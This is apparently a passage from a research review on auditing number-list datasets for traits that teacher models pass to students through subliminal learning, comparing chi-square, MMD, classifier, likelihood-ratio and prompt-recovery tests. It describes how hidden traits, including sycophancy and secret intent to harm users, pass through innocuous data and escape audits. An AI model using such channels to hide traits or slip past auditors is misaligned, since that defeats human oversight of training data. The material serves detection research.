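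A trait can change which numbers a model writes without changing how often each number appears overall. Suppose a model without the trait writes 412 and 738 equally often. With the trait, it chooses 412 60% of the time when the last number in the request is odd, and 40% of the time when it is even. If both kinds of request are equally common, the total counts do not change, so a chi-square test on them cannot detect the trait, however large the file is. An auditor who compared the replies to the two kinds of request would find it easily.

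Frequency tests can still be useful despite the shuffling result. That result shows what the student needs in order to learn the trait, but a test may detect differences that the student does not learn from. Zur and colleagues found such differences in the counts from Qwen, one of the model families in which shuffling weakened transfer.

Tang and colleagues found that counts can also carry much of the trait, at least in small models without chat training. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, to prefer an animal, and recorded how often each number came first in its replies. They then took lists from the untuned model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those frequencies. When the preferred animal was the dog, students gave "dog" a probability of 73.0% after training on the teacher's real lists, 45.9% after the redrawn lists and 1.1% after control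 lists. The redrawn lists thus kept 62% of the increase over the control. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, this share ranged from 40% to 92%.

It mattered which numbers were frequent. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, the effect fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons. A summary such as entropy measures only how concentrated the frequencies are, so it would miss what the students learned from.

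However, the teachers' replies in these Pythia files contained only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers on average, so there was hardly any order for redrawing to remove. Among teachers that wrote 1.5 to 5 numbers per reply, the redrawn lists kept only 11% of the effect in the fully trained model. In OLMo-1B, a larger model, the redrawn lists kept 5% to 36% of the effect for a preference for elephants, even though the strongest teachers there also mostly wrote one number. The owl files have up to ten numbers per reply, so the shuffling experiments on larger chat models are probably a better guide to them.

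The untuned Pythia model wrote 12.8 numbers per reply on average. The fine-tuned teachers wrote fewer, probably because their training examples consisted of an animal's name followed by an end-of-text token. An auditor could have separated the files immediately by comparing reply lengths, but the difference would have reflected the training format rather than a preference for dogs.

When counting how often each number appears, the first number in each reply is worth testing separately. At two earlier checkpoints of Pythia-160M, lists redrawn from the first-number frequencies kept 41% and 46% of the effect for teachers with longer replies, compared with 32% and 22% for lists redrawn from the frequencies at all positions. Counting all positions together may therefore obscure a difference that is clearest at the start.

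### What a test has to examine

Each account implies a different test:

| Account | Counts of single numbers | Order and request | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Linked numbers occur too often | Not required | A list of linked numbers from the base model |
| Divergence tokens | Differences may cancel out | Essential | The model's choices under different traits |
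| Non-semantic links | May change in unpredictable ways | May matter | The base model, or files from teachers with known traits |
| Log-linearity | Matter only as part of the reply | Essential | Each reply's probability with and without the trait prompt |

Some of these accounts are compatible. The total gap in a file can grow over thousands of lists, as log-linearity predicts, while a few divergence tokens account for most of the gap within each list. Accidental connections in the weights could determine which tokens those are.

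The entanglement and divergence-token explanations conflict more directly over whether counts are enough to detect a trait. For chat models that write full lists, the shuffling results favour the divergence-token explanation, but the Pythia results show that this need not hold for every model. Counting takes little effort, so an auditor might as well start there, but a negative result would leave unexamined most of the places where a trait could change the numbers.

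Researchers also disagree about how regular the change is. Blank and colleagues describe the student as learning to imitate a fixed vector, but Hadley and Gultepe found this only when they had created the teacher's trait by adding a vector. When they gave the teacher a system prompt instead, students sometimes learned the preference at least as well, but the change in their activations did not resemble the animal's vector. The two groups used different models and constructed their vectors differently, which may explain the disagreement. If Hadley and Gultepe are right, a pattern learned from a teacher steered to prefer owls might not help an auditor recognise a teacher prompted to prefer them.

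The kind of trait may also matter. Madl found that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, did not depend on related output vectors the way a preference for a brand name did. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even though the training targets excluded words that signalled agreement or correction, and four audits failed to detect it. A test that works for favourite animals may therefore fail for a trait that appears only in certain situations.

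## Comparing a suspect dataset with a control dataset

With control data, an auditor can replace the null hypothesis of ideal randomness with a more useful one, that the suspect file has the same distribution as trait-free output from the same model. If P gives the trait-free model's probability of a reply y to a request x, and Q gives the unknown source's, the null hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every request and reply.

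*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this comparison for language models to check whether companies that sell access to an open-weight model serve the version its developer released. The test needs some changes to work on an owl file.

### Building the control

The best control comes from running the model on the same requests as the suspect file, because replies can copy numbers from the requests. Hadley and Gultepe show an owl-loving Gemma 2B teacher's reply to a request containing 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483. The reply consists of those five numbers written twice, in different orders. In their two other examples, the reply begins by repeating every number in the request. If the control used different requests, its most common numbers would differ from the suspect file's for that reason alone.

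The full prompt also has to match across the two datasets, including text that the software adds. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's default template inserts the current date, so the same script gives the model a different prompt the next day. Qwen2.5's template fills an empty system prompt with default text. An owl instruction replaces that text, so a control with an empty system prompt contains default text that the owl prompt lacks.

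Temperature, numerical precision and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens should match too. With 250 replies from each source, Gao and colleagues' best test could barely distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but other tests could with more replies. An owl file has 10,000 replies, so even a small mismatch in precision might produce a significant difference.

A formatting error can also cause a test to reject the null hypothesis. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that one company's interface dropped the space at the start of each reply. A test that compared replies character by character then rejected the null hypothesis every time. After they restored the space, the test rejected it 21% of the time.

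The control also has to pass through the same filter. If one teacher breaks the required format more often, its file will lack replies to some requests, so the auditor should compare only requests that have a reply in both files. Before testing the suspect file, it is worth generating two control files and comparing them with each other. A test with a threshold of 0.01 should reject about one such pair in a hundred.

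### Why one control is not enough

An owl teacher differs from an unprompted model both in having a system prompt and in what that prompt is about. Hadley and Gultepe's prompt also tells the model to imbue its answers with its love of the animal, which could change a list of numbers whatever the animal is. To separate these effects, the auditor can generate a second control using the same prompt with an unrelated object, such as "You love violins. You think about violins all the time." If the suspect file differs from the unprompted control but not from the violin file, the comparison gives evidence of a system prompt but not of one about owls.

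Researchers already use such controls when measuring transfer to students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* gives its control teachers the same prompt template with unspecified traits, although the prompts can differ in length. Tang and colleagues made placebo teachers as controls for teachers that acquired a preference through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They made the placebo teachers by fine-tuning the same model on documents that did not mention animals.

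Gao and colleagues had to deal with two controls as well, because a company could legitimately serve either 32-bit or 16-bit weights. They tested each company's output against both and flagged it only if both p-values were below the threshold. This amounts to using

p = max(p₁, p₂).

If the output matches one of the controls, the p-value for that control falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, so the chance that both p-values do is also at most 1%. Requiring both to be below 0.01 therefore needs no Bonferroni correction, but it reduces power.

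A file that differs from both controls need not come from an owl teacher, since a cat teacher's file could also differ from both. To test for owls specifically, the auditor needs a score chosen in advance to respond to them, such as the frequency of owl-linked numbers, which Zur and colleagues compared across different animals' files. The auditor then computes the score for the suspect file and for files from K other prompts with the same wording. If R of those files score at least as high as the suspect file,

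p = (1 + R)/(K + 1).

If a suspect file scores higher than the files from 99 other prompts, its p-value is 0.01. Generating more numbers from a single violin prompt cannot replace the other 98 prompts, because it doesn't measure how much the score varies between prompts. The calculation assumes that a suspect teacher not told to love owls would have had a prompt similar to the other 99.

### Comparing the numbers one at a time

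The two-sample chi-square test compares how often each number occurs. If number i occurs Aᵢ times in the suspect file and Bᵢ times in a control with the same total,

χ² = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)² / (Aᵢ + Bᵢ).

For the 1,000 values from 0 to 999, the statistic has 999 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 1,106 only 1% of the time if the null hypothesis is true and the numbers are independent.

Suppose each file has 100,000 numbers and the trait doubles the frequency of 087 from 0.1% to 0.2%. It then appears about 200 times in the suspect file and 100 times in the control, which adds about 33 to χ². But χ² has a standard deviation of 45 from chance alone, so the chi-square test detects the change only about 6% of the time. Testing each of the 1,000 numbers separately, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00001, would detect it about 91% of the time. The chi-square test is better when a trait changes hundreds of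 numbers slightly.

If some numbers are rare, the auditor may need to group them into larger categories. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a check on commercially hosted models, forms its categories from the trusted reference alone, so the suspect data cannot influence them. Grouping numbers after seeing where the two files differ would exaggerate the difference.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, described earlier, uses the order of the values. If F(v) is the share of numbers no larger than v, its statistic is

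D = maxᵥ |F_A(v) − F_B(v)|.

With 100,000 numbers in each file, a gap of 0.73 percentage points is significant at the 0.01 level. The test would detect a general shift towards high numbers, but the doubled frequency of 087 produces a gap of only 0.1 points. If a trait makes some numbers more common and nearby numbers less common, the changes largely cancel. No account of subliminal learning predicts that the affected numbers lie near each other, so the test is a poor choice for raw values.

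Both tests also ignore the order of numbers within a reply and how the numbers depend on the request, so neither would detect the teacher described earlier that favours 412 after odd requests and 738 after even ones.

### Permuting whole replies

The thresholds above assume that every number is an independent draw, but copying, as Gemma does, can badly violate this assumption. Suppose every reply contains five random numbers, each written twice. Two files of replies from the same teacher to different requests would then have an average χ² of 1,998 instead of 999, and the test would always reject. If both files instead contain replies to the same requests, with numbers copied from those requests, their counts agree more closely than independent draws would, so the test misses real differences.

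A permutation test avoids the problem by working out from the data how much the statistic varies by chance. The auditor computes the statistic, reassigns the labels "suspect" and "control" at random, and computes it again. After B random relabellings, of which S give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is

p = (1 + S)/(B + 1).

With 999 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

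The shuffle must exchange dataset labels between whole replies. If the null hypothesis is true, two replies to the same request are draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them makes no difference on average. Exchanging single numbers would break up the copied pairs and produce files whose counts vary less than those of real files. In the example of five numbers written twice, χ² would average about 999 after such a shuffle, so two ordinary control files with a χ² near 1,998 would appear very different.

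Gao and colleagues shuffle whole replies between the two samples. When both files answer the same requests, the auditor can instead swap the two replies to each request with probability one half, which keeps the requests balanced between the samples. This method still requires the replies to be independent of each other, so it is not valid for a file generated with the same random seed for every request.

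### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares replies as strings. It starts from a kernel k(y, y′), a measure of how similar two replies are, and checks whether replies from the same file resemble each other more than replies from different files do:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are different replies from the suspect file, and b and b′ are different replies from the control. The expected value is zero if the two files have the same distribution. Relabelling whole replies gives the p-value.

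The kernel determines what the test can find. Gao and colleagues had the best results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two strings match. The strings "654, 823" and "654, 571" match at five of their eight characters. But "54, 823" and "654, 823" do not match at any position, because the missing digit shifts everything after it. Comparing whole numbers, the first with the first and so on, therefore makes more sense for number lists.

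Gao and colleagues prove that, even then, the test detects only changes in how often each number occurs at each position. Suppose the control teacher writes either "412, 412" or "738, 738", and the trait teacher writes either "412, 738" or "738, 412", with equal probability. In both files, the two numbers are equally common at each position, so the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts shared substrings of every length can detect any difference given enough data, but it is slow and had less power in the small-sample experiments. Counting shared pairs of neighbouring numbers would detect the difference in this example with less computation.

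For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per passage from each source. At a threshold of 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five models. Some had compressed weights, and others carried a watermark, a pattern in word choice that identifies a provider's text. Power varied greatly from model to model, as these results show:

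| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. This suggests that an auditor could find traces of one kind of training in an unrelated kind of output, but a positive result does not show what the training was about. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Llama models, it flagged 11.

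The test does not transfer directly to owl files, because Gao and colleagues' kernel sets the similarity of two replies to zero unless they answer the same request. In an owl file, nearly every request is different and has only one reply, so the suspect file contains almost no pairs to compare. The auditor could compare replies to different requests, but the test would then miss changes that depend on the request.

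### Tests that need one reply per request

Zhu and colleagues designed a test for sources that supply only one reply per request. The auditor generates m control replies to the same request, gives every reply a score, and finds where the suspect reply ranks:

r = (L + U × E)/m.

L is the number of control replies with a lower score, E is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If both sources have the same distribution, the values of r over many requests are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The score measures how far down the control model's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens are. The auditor therefore needs the control model's probabilities, whereas MMD needs only the text, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

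The researchers tried three hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, using ordinary chat questions as requests. They varied the share of replies that came from the altered model and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 1. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was below 0.10 for every test. These prompts change a conversation far more than an owl instruction is likely to change a list of numbers, so power on number lists may be closer to the low 8-bit results.

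The rank test can miss a trait that raises the scores for half of the requests and lowers them for the other half, because the combined ranks can still be evenly spread.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the same model on two different graphics processors. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores rejected at most 0.4% of the time, probably because both sets of replies answered the same requests. MMD rejected 8% to 14% of the time, which could mean that the hardware slightly changed the output or that the test's p-values were too small. Comparing two control files on the auditor's own equipment would help show which explanation is right.

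Testing repeatedly as data arrive normally increases the number of false alarms. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, avoid this by comparing each new observation y with K fresh control samples y₁ to y_K, using a positive score T chosen before y arrives:

E = (K + 1) T(y) / (T(y) + Σⱼ T(yⱼ)).

If the null hypothesis is true, E has an expected value of 1. The auditor multiplies the values of E together and rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a threshold of 0.01. The chance of a false alarm stays below α even if the auditor checks after every observation. A badly chosen score reduces power but does not raise this limit. For an owl file, the control replies would have to answer the same request as the suspect reply.

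### Training a classifier to tell the files apart

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on part of the suspect and control files and then tries it on replies kept out of training. If the files have the same distribution, the classifier should be right half the time. If it labels h of m held-out replies correctly, with equal numbers from each file,

z = (h − m/2) / √(m/4).

A classifier that gets 5,200 of 10,000 replies right has an accuracy of only 52%, but z is 4, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.0001.

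Both replies to a request should be in the same set, either training or held-out. Otherwise, a classifier might memorise a suspect reply during training and then give the "suspect" label to a control reply that copied the same numbers. These errors could hide a real difference.

A negative result applies only to the features and type of classifier used. Logistic regression on number counts, for example, can't detect patterns that depend on the order of the numbers or on the request. A neural network that reads both the request and the reply could detect such patterns, but might need much more data.

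Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models from their random numbers and strings. They compute 179 features of each reply and average a classifier's scores across many replies. The chance of ranking two sources wrongly falls exponentially with the number of separate replies. Zhang et al. set their threshold using batches of replies from the trusted model, before collecting any suspect data. An auditor could set a threshold the same way using control files.

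Their method can also detect a source that only sometimes uses a different model. On pairs of models that a pilot study had found sufficiently different, it had an average power of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% when 30% of the replies came from a substitute. A file that mixes owl replies with ordinary ones presents a similar problem, but a system prompt probably changes the numbers less than replacing the model does.

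### The panda experiment

Van der Weijden and colleagues used the logistic regression described earlier to compare 30,000 panda replies with control data, and its AUC was only 0.53. From this and the matching peaks in the two files, they concluded that no specific number produced the preference.

The paper does not report how many replies the researchers used to test the classifier. With n held-out replies from each file, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 1/√(6n).

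| Held-out replies per file | Standard error | Distance of 0.53 from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.7 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 2.3 standard errors |
| 6,000 | 0.005 | 5.7 standard errors |

The paper does not say whether the AUC was computed on held-out data. If it was, and a fifth of the data was held out, as is common (6,000 replies from each file), the result would be strong evidence that the files differ. But a logistic regression also fits chance patterns in its training data. With 30,000 replies per file, about 170 meaningless features would be enough to produce an AUC of 0.53 on that data.

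The paper does not name the classifier's features either. If they were counts of numbers, the result gives no evidence about the order of the numbers or their dependence on the request, which the shuffling experiments suggest are important in chat models.

A low AUC also doesn't rule out a role for specific numbers. Suppose six numbers each make up 0.2% of the numbers in the panda replies, compared with 0.1% in the control replies. At least one of the six would appear in about 11% of ten-number panda replies and 6% of control replies, so even a classifier that checked for exactly those six would have an AUC of only 0.53. But in files of 10,000 replies, each of the six would occur about 200 times instead of 100, and a simple count would probably find them.

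The files almost certainly differ, because they had different effects on students. The matching peaks are weak evidence that the files are the same, since the peaks come from habits the teacher and the control model share. The researchers also generated their data with a fixed random seed. If the seed determined the draws for both files, the two would resemble each other more than independently generated files.

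Even a much higher AUC would not have shown a preference for pandas. The only control data came from a model with no system prompt, so the classifier could have been detecting the presence of a system prompt.

A different file from the same study might have been easier to distinguish from its control. When the researchers replaced animals with politicians, Qwen students trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher answered "Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for control students. If stronger transfer reflects a larger change in the numbers, the classifier would be worth trying again on the Trump file.

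### Stronger transfer with fewer digits

Van der Weijden and colleagues also varied the range of the numbers, with all other settings unchanged. Besides the original range of 0 to 999, they had Qwen teachers write numbers from 10 to 99 and from 0 to 9. They expected transfer to weaken because a smaller range leaves less room for a hidden signal. To measure transfer, they divided the odds that a student names the animal by the same odds for a control student, then took the logarithm. This log-odds ratio rose as the range shrank for every animal except the panda.

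They suggest that a smaller range concentrates the signal in fewer distinct tokens. This does not fit Qwen well, because Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time and uses the same ten digit tokens for every range. However, each digit appears in fewer contexts when the numbers are shorter. A student would then see the same choice more often, which might make a small preference easier to learn.

Whatever the explanation, the one-digit files would be a better place to start with a count test. If a trait changed the distribution by the same overall amount, a chi-square test on ten digits would need only about an eighth as much data as one on 1,000 possible numbers. The paper reports no classifier result for the shorter ranges, and its only classifier result is for the one animal that broke the pattern.

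### Comparing what the files do to a model

Hadley and Gultepe fed the untrained model 512 replies from each of several steered teachers and 512 control replies, then averaged its internal activations for each set. The difference between the averages showed no relation to the vector that had steered the teacher. The gradients, which show how training on the replies would change those activations, aligned with the vector in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. For teachers with a system prompt, neither method identified the animal.

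These comparisons may have missed a weak signal. Hadley and Gultepe had 30,000 replies from each teacher, and using all of them would have reduced the random error in the averages by a factor of about 7.7. The successful comparisons also relied on knowing each animal's vector in advance, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably could not have identified the trait without it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* provides the clearest evidence that number files can reveal the trait. Its method, SALVE, uses text optimisation to recover a prompt from a dataset. The researchers took four sets of 10,000 animal-trait examples from Qwen2.5-7B and replaced a growing share with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher. Whenever the mixture still changed the student's preference, the recovered prompts named the right animal in some runs. SALVE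 does not provide a p-value as a two-sample test does, but its success is strong evidence that such files contain a recognisable trace of the animal.

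## Scoring the numbers with a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a reply, and those probabilities change with the system prompt. An auditor who can run the model that wrote a file can therefore compute which prompt makes the file more probable. Comparing the file's probability under an owl prompt with its probability under a control prompt is the most powerful possible test of one prompt against the other, provided the auditor has the right model and both prompts. Auditors rarely have all three, and much of the recent research is about how well the test works without them.

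### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which test is best when both hypotheses assign exact probabilities to the data. Suppose a teacher can write only four different replies:

| Reply | Probability without the trait | Probability with the trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| B | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| C | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| D | 90% | 79% | 0.9 |

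An auditor who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can flag any set of replies whose probabilities without the trait add up to 5% or less. Flagging C alone reaches that limit and catches the trait teacher 9% of the time. Flagging A and B also reaches the limit but catches it 12% of the time, because A and B have the highest ratios and so give the most power for each point of false-positive rate.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma generalises this. No test with the same false-positive rate has more power than one that flags data when the likelihood ratio, P(data | trait) / P(data | control), exceeds a threshold. Any other test flags some data with a lower ratio in place of data with a higher one, which can only reduce its power.

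For a file of independent replies, the ratio is a product with one factor per reply. Its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with. If x is a request and y the reply to it, each reply contributes

Λ(y) = log P(y | trait prompt, x) − log P(y | control prompt, x),

and the auditor adds up Λ over the file. The preference gap described earlier is the same quantity with an average over several neutral prompts in place of the single control.

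### Why order and context count

The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, each given everything before it:

log P(y | s, x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where s is the system prompt. If the owl prompt raises the probability of a 2 after "654, 8" from 20% to 30%, a 2 in that position adds log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 nats, to Λ. If the prompt lowers the probability of a 2 somewhere else, a 2 there subtracts from the total, whereas a frequency table counts both cases together.

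The teacher described earlier favours 412 over 738 by 60% to 40% after odd requests and 738 by the same margin after even ones, while a model without the trait chooses evenly. Each reply that follows the trait's preference adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, and each reply that goes against it subtracts 0.22. Over 1,000 replies, the total averages about +20 if the teacher has the trait and −20 if it does not, with a standard deviation of about 6 in both cases. The likelihood ratio therefore separates the two teachers almost perfectly, even though the overall counts of 412 and 738 do not distinguish them.

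### What the test needs

The auditor must first suspect a trait and write a prompt for it. The lemma guarantees the best power only against that exact prompt, so a test built for an owl prompt may have little power against an otter prompt. The auditor also needs the requests, and either the model's weights or an interface that returns the probability of a given text.

Sampler settings can also make the probabilities that produced a list differ from the model's plain probabilities. The cat, dog, eagle and owl lists in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* came from Qwen2.5 at temperature 1, with the model's other default settings. At each position, these limited the choice to the 20 most likely tokens, dropped the least likely of those once the rest covered 80% of the probability, and penalised tokens that had already appeared. An auditor who scores such lists with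 the plain probabilities loses some power, but can still control the false-positive rate by scoring control lists generated with the same settings.

Copying the truncation exactly could lead the auditor to reject a genuine owl file. A token outside the permitted set has probability zero, so one such token would rule out the owl prompt. This could happen if the auditor's wording differs slightly from the teacher's real prompt.

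### Scoring with a base model

An auditor may have access only to a model related to the one that wrote the file. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested one kind of related model, the base model from which developers had trained the chat model. The experiment is based on the idea that a base model learns to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If so, the base model's probabilities should already partly reflect how an assistant that loves owls would write.

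The teachers were copies of OLMo 3 7B Instruct prompted to love owls, eagles or trains, plus one copy with only the default system message. Each wrote 1,000 number lists. A base model has no place for a system prompt, so Amram put each reply in a plain-text transcript under a short header describing the assistant. Every header opens with the same sentence introducing a series of dialogues with an AI assistant. The owl header continues with "The assistant loves owls", and the train header does the same for trains. The neutral header describes the assistant only as reading messages and replying. The base model then scored each list under two headers, and Λ was the difference between the scores. Amram did not fit anything to labelled examples.

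Amram also calculated the ceiling by computing the same statistic with the chat model and its real system prompts. The table gives AUCs for number lists. For sums over 30 lists, both teachers answered the same 30 requests.

| Teachers compared | Base model, 1 list | Base model, 10 lists | Base model, 30 lists | Generating model, 1 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls and trains | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
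| Owls and eagles | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Owls and no prompt | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The last column shows how much information one short list can contain. For owls against no prompt, the base model's AUC on single lists was 0.54, while the generating model reached 0.97 on lists from the same two teachers. The 0.97 partly reflects the presence of an unusual system prompt. The owl and eagle prompts differ only in the animal, so comparing them better isolates the animal's effect. In that comparison, the generating model separated the two teachers perfectly with ten lists.

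The base model's scores separated the lists least well in the comparison with no prompt, where the generating model's scores separated them best. The neutral header may poorly describe a chat model running on its default message. A further experiment suggests that the result is sensitive to such details. Amram added a sentence to each animal prompt telling the teacher not to mention the animal, and changed the headers to match. Although a list of numbers can't mention an owl anyway, the AUC for owls against trains fell to 0.60 with 30 lists, and the AUC for owls against no prompt rose to 0.92.

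The base model could not separate two prompts that gave the teacher a secret desire, one to harm the user and the other to become the user's closest friend. Its AUC on number lists was 0.52 with 30 lists, compared with 0.88 on written answers to everyday dilemmas. These prompts may hardly change the numbers, or may change them in ways the base model can't detect.

The AUCs for 30 lists are also less precise than they look. When Amram shuffled the teachers' labels, so that no real difference remained, the middle 90% of the AUCs still ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The sums all draw on the same 1,000 lists per teacher, so a small accidental difference between the two sets affects every sum, and the effect grows as more lists are added together. The 0.70 for owls against no prompt is only a little outside that range. In other runs, with different random subsets of lists, it was 0.75, and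 the AUC for owls against trains was between 0.90 and 0.92.

An auditor who only has a model from a different family may still be able to use it. In distinguishing OLMo's written answers under the secret-harm prompt from its answers with no prompt, Qwen2.5's base model reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for OLMo's own base model. Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61 with the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, and that later training makes them differ. These tests used written answers, so it is not yet known whether a base model can detect the patterns in another family's numbers, which are much more model-specific.

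### Does the score identify the trait?

Amram checked whether the header had to name the right animal by scoring owl lists against train lists with other headers in place of the owl one. With 30 lists, the AUC in this run was 0.91 for the owl header, 0.85 for a header about birds, and 0.72 to 0.73 for headers about animals in general or about dogs. This order is good evidence that the base model responds to the meaning of the header. But an auditor who suspected dogs, and tested only dogs against trains, would get a positive result from an owl file. On Qwen's number lists, any animal-loving header worked about as well as the specific one.

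On written answers, headers about eagles or trains separated owl-loving teachers from unprompted ones about as well as the owl header did, and even the header about secret harm did much better than chance. A likelihood ratio against a neutral prompt may therefore detect only that the teacher had some system prompt, as may a comparison with a single unprompted control file.

The size of the score can be as misleading as its sign. If Λ were the true log-likelihood ratio and the two teachers were equally likely beforehand, a score of 5 would mean odds of e⁵, or 148 to 1. Amram fitted the relation between score and odds and found that each nat of the base model's score corresponded to about 0.75 nats of evidence for owls against trains, 0.49 for owls against eagles, and 0.11 for owls against no prompt. In the no-prompt comparison, a score of 5 therefore raises even odds to only 1.7 to 1.

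Adding up the scores from 30 lists also adds up their exaggeration. Amram measured this exaggeration with log-loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the correct teacher. Someone who always answered 50–50 would have a log-loss of 0.69. Taken at face value, the base model's scores for owls against no prompt had a log-loss of 6.8, because they often gave the correct teacher a very low probability. The generating model's scores did not exaggerate the evidence, and on number lists they slightly understated it.

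An auditor can correct the scores by having the audited model write lists under each of the two prompts, scoring those lists, and calculating the correction from them. This reduced the log-loss from 6.8 to 0.66, so the odds were no longer overconfident, but they were barely better than guessing. Corrections calculated from a different model or a different pair of traits did not work. An auditor who has only the file and can't get new lists from the model has no reliable way to turn the base model's score into odds.

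### Asking a model what it sees

Cloud and colleagues tried the simpler method of showing the lists to a capable model and asking about the trait, but these prompted classifiers could not reliably detect the traits. They also tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. This failed too, and Hadley and Gultepe note that it failed even with hundreds or thousands of examples. Cloud and colleagues also inspected many lists themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

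Amram gave the classifiers an easier task. Each was given the two candidate system prompts and one list, and had to choose which assistant wrote the list. Amram asked in both orders, to cancel a preference for the answer "A" or "B", and added up the results over 30 lists. For owls against trains, the generating model had an AUC of 0.61 and GPT-4.1 had 0.68, far below the base model's 0.96. For owls against eagles, they had 0.77 and 0.76, which is not clearly worse than the base model's 0.84. Owls and eagles were the main example in an earlier version of the paper, but Amram switched to trains after a correction to the scoring improved the classifiers' results, so the contrast between 0.96 and 0.68 comes from an example that favours the method.

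The classifiers' AUCs for owls against no prompt were 0.02 and 0.21. Amram counts these as failures, since the classifiers nearly always chose the wrong teacher. But an AUC of 0.02 means that the scores separated the two teachers almost perfectly, with the labels reversed. An auditor who could generate lists from both teachers would notice this and switch the labels, and would then do better than the base model did.

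A plausible reason scoring works better than asking is that a model asked the question has to judge how each prompt would have changed the digits. To compute Λ, the auditor runs the model under each prompt, so the model's probabilities already reflect that change.

### Searching for a prompt nobody has named

When there is no suspect, the auditor can try many prompts and see which one makes the file most probable. SALVE, introduced earlier, automates that search. Its theoretical basis is close to the Neyman–Pearson statistic. Let s* be the prompt that produced the file, and let the loss L(s) be the average of −log P(y | x, s) over the file's replies. In expectation,

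L(s) = H + KL(P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s)),

averaged over requests, where H is the entropy of the teacher's replies and does not depend on s. The KL term, an average log-likelihood ratio between the true prompt and the candidate, is lowest for the true prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss.

The researchers also argue that the minimum is unique. They extend an earlier theorem, which says that different inputs almost surely put a model in different internal states, to the model's output probabilities. The argument treats weights as exact real numbers and assumes sampling from the full distribution, while real files are finite and come from truncated sampling. It also doesn't establish how much worse the second-best prompt is. A prompt with an unrelated meaning could come so close that 10,000 lists would not be enough to distinguish the two, so the search has to be tested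 experimentally.

Searching through possible sentences is hard because text can't be adjusted gradually, so SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replaces the words of the system prompt. It adjusts these vectors by gradient descent to lower the loss on the file, keeping the model's weights fixed. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model's reply puts the vectors into words.

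The answers are often generic or garbled, so SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial prompts, generates 16 possible next sentences for each, and scores the 64 results by their loss on 256 of the file's lists. The best four go on to the next round, for up to 12 rounds. A run takes about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 teachers, each with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The losses below are averages per token on lists held out from the search.

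| Prompt | Loss in nats | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA, a gradient search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | |
| OPRO, in which GPT-5.4-mini proposes prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

SALVE's prompts closed about three quarters of the gap between the default prompt and the real one. As system prompts, they made the model name the right animal in 88% of answers. The best prompt for the cat file describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

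GBDA's gibberish prompts closed 60% of the gap but hardly changed the model's favourite animal. A large fall in loss is therefore not evidence of any particular trait. Most of the fall can come from replacing the default prompt, and only the last part seems to require the animal. LARGO's best prompt for the owl file came close in another way, by praising "Bumblebee like birds".

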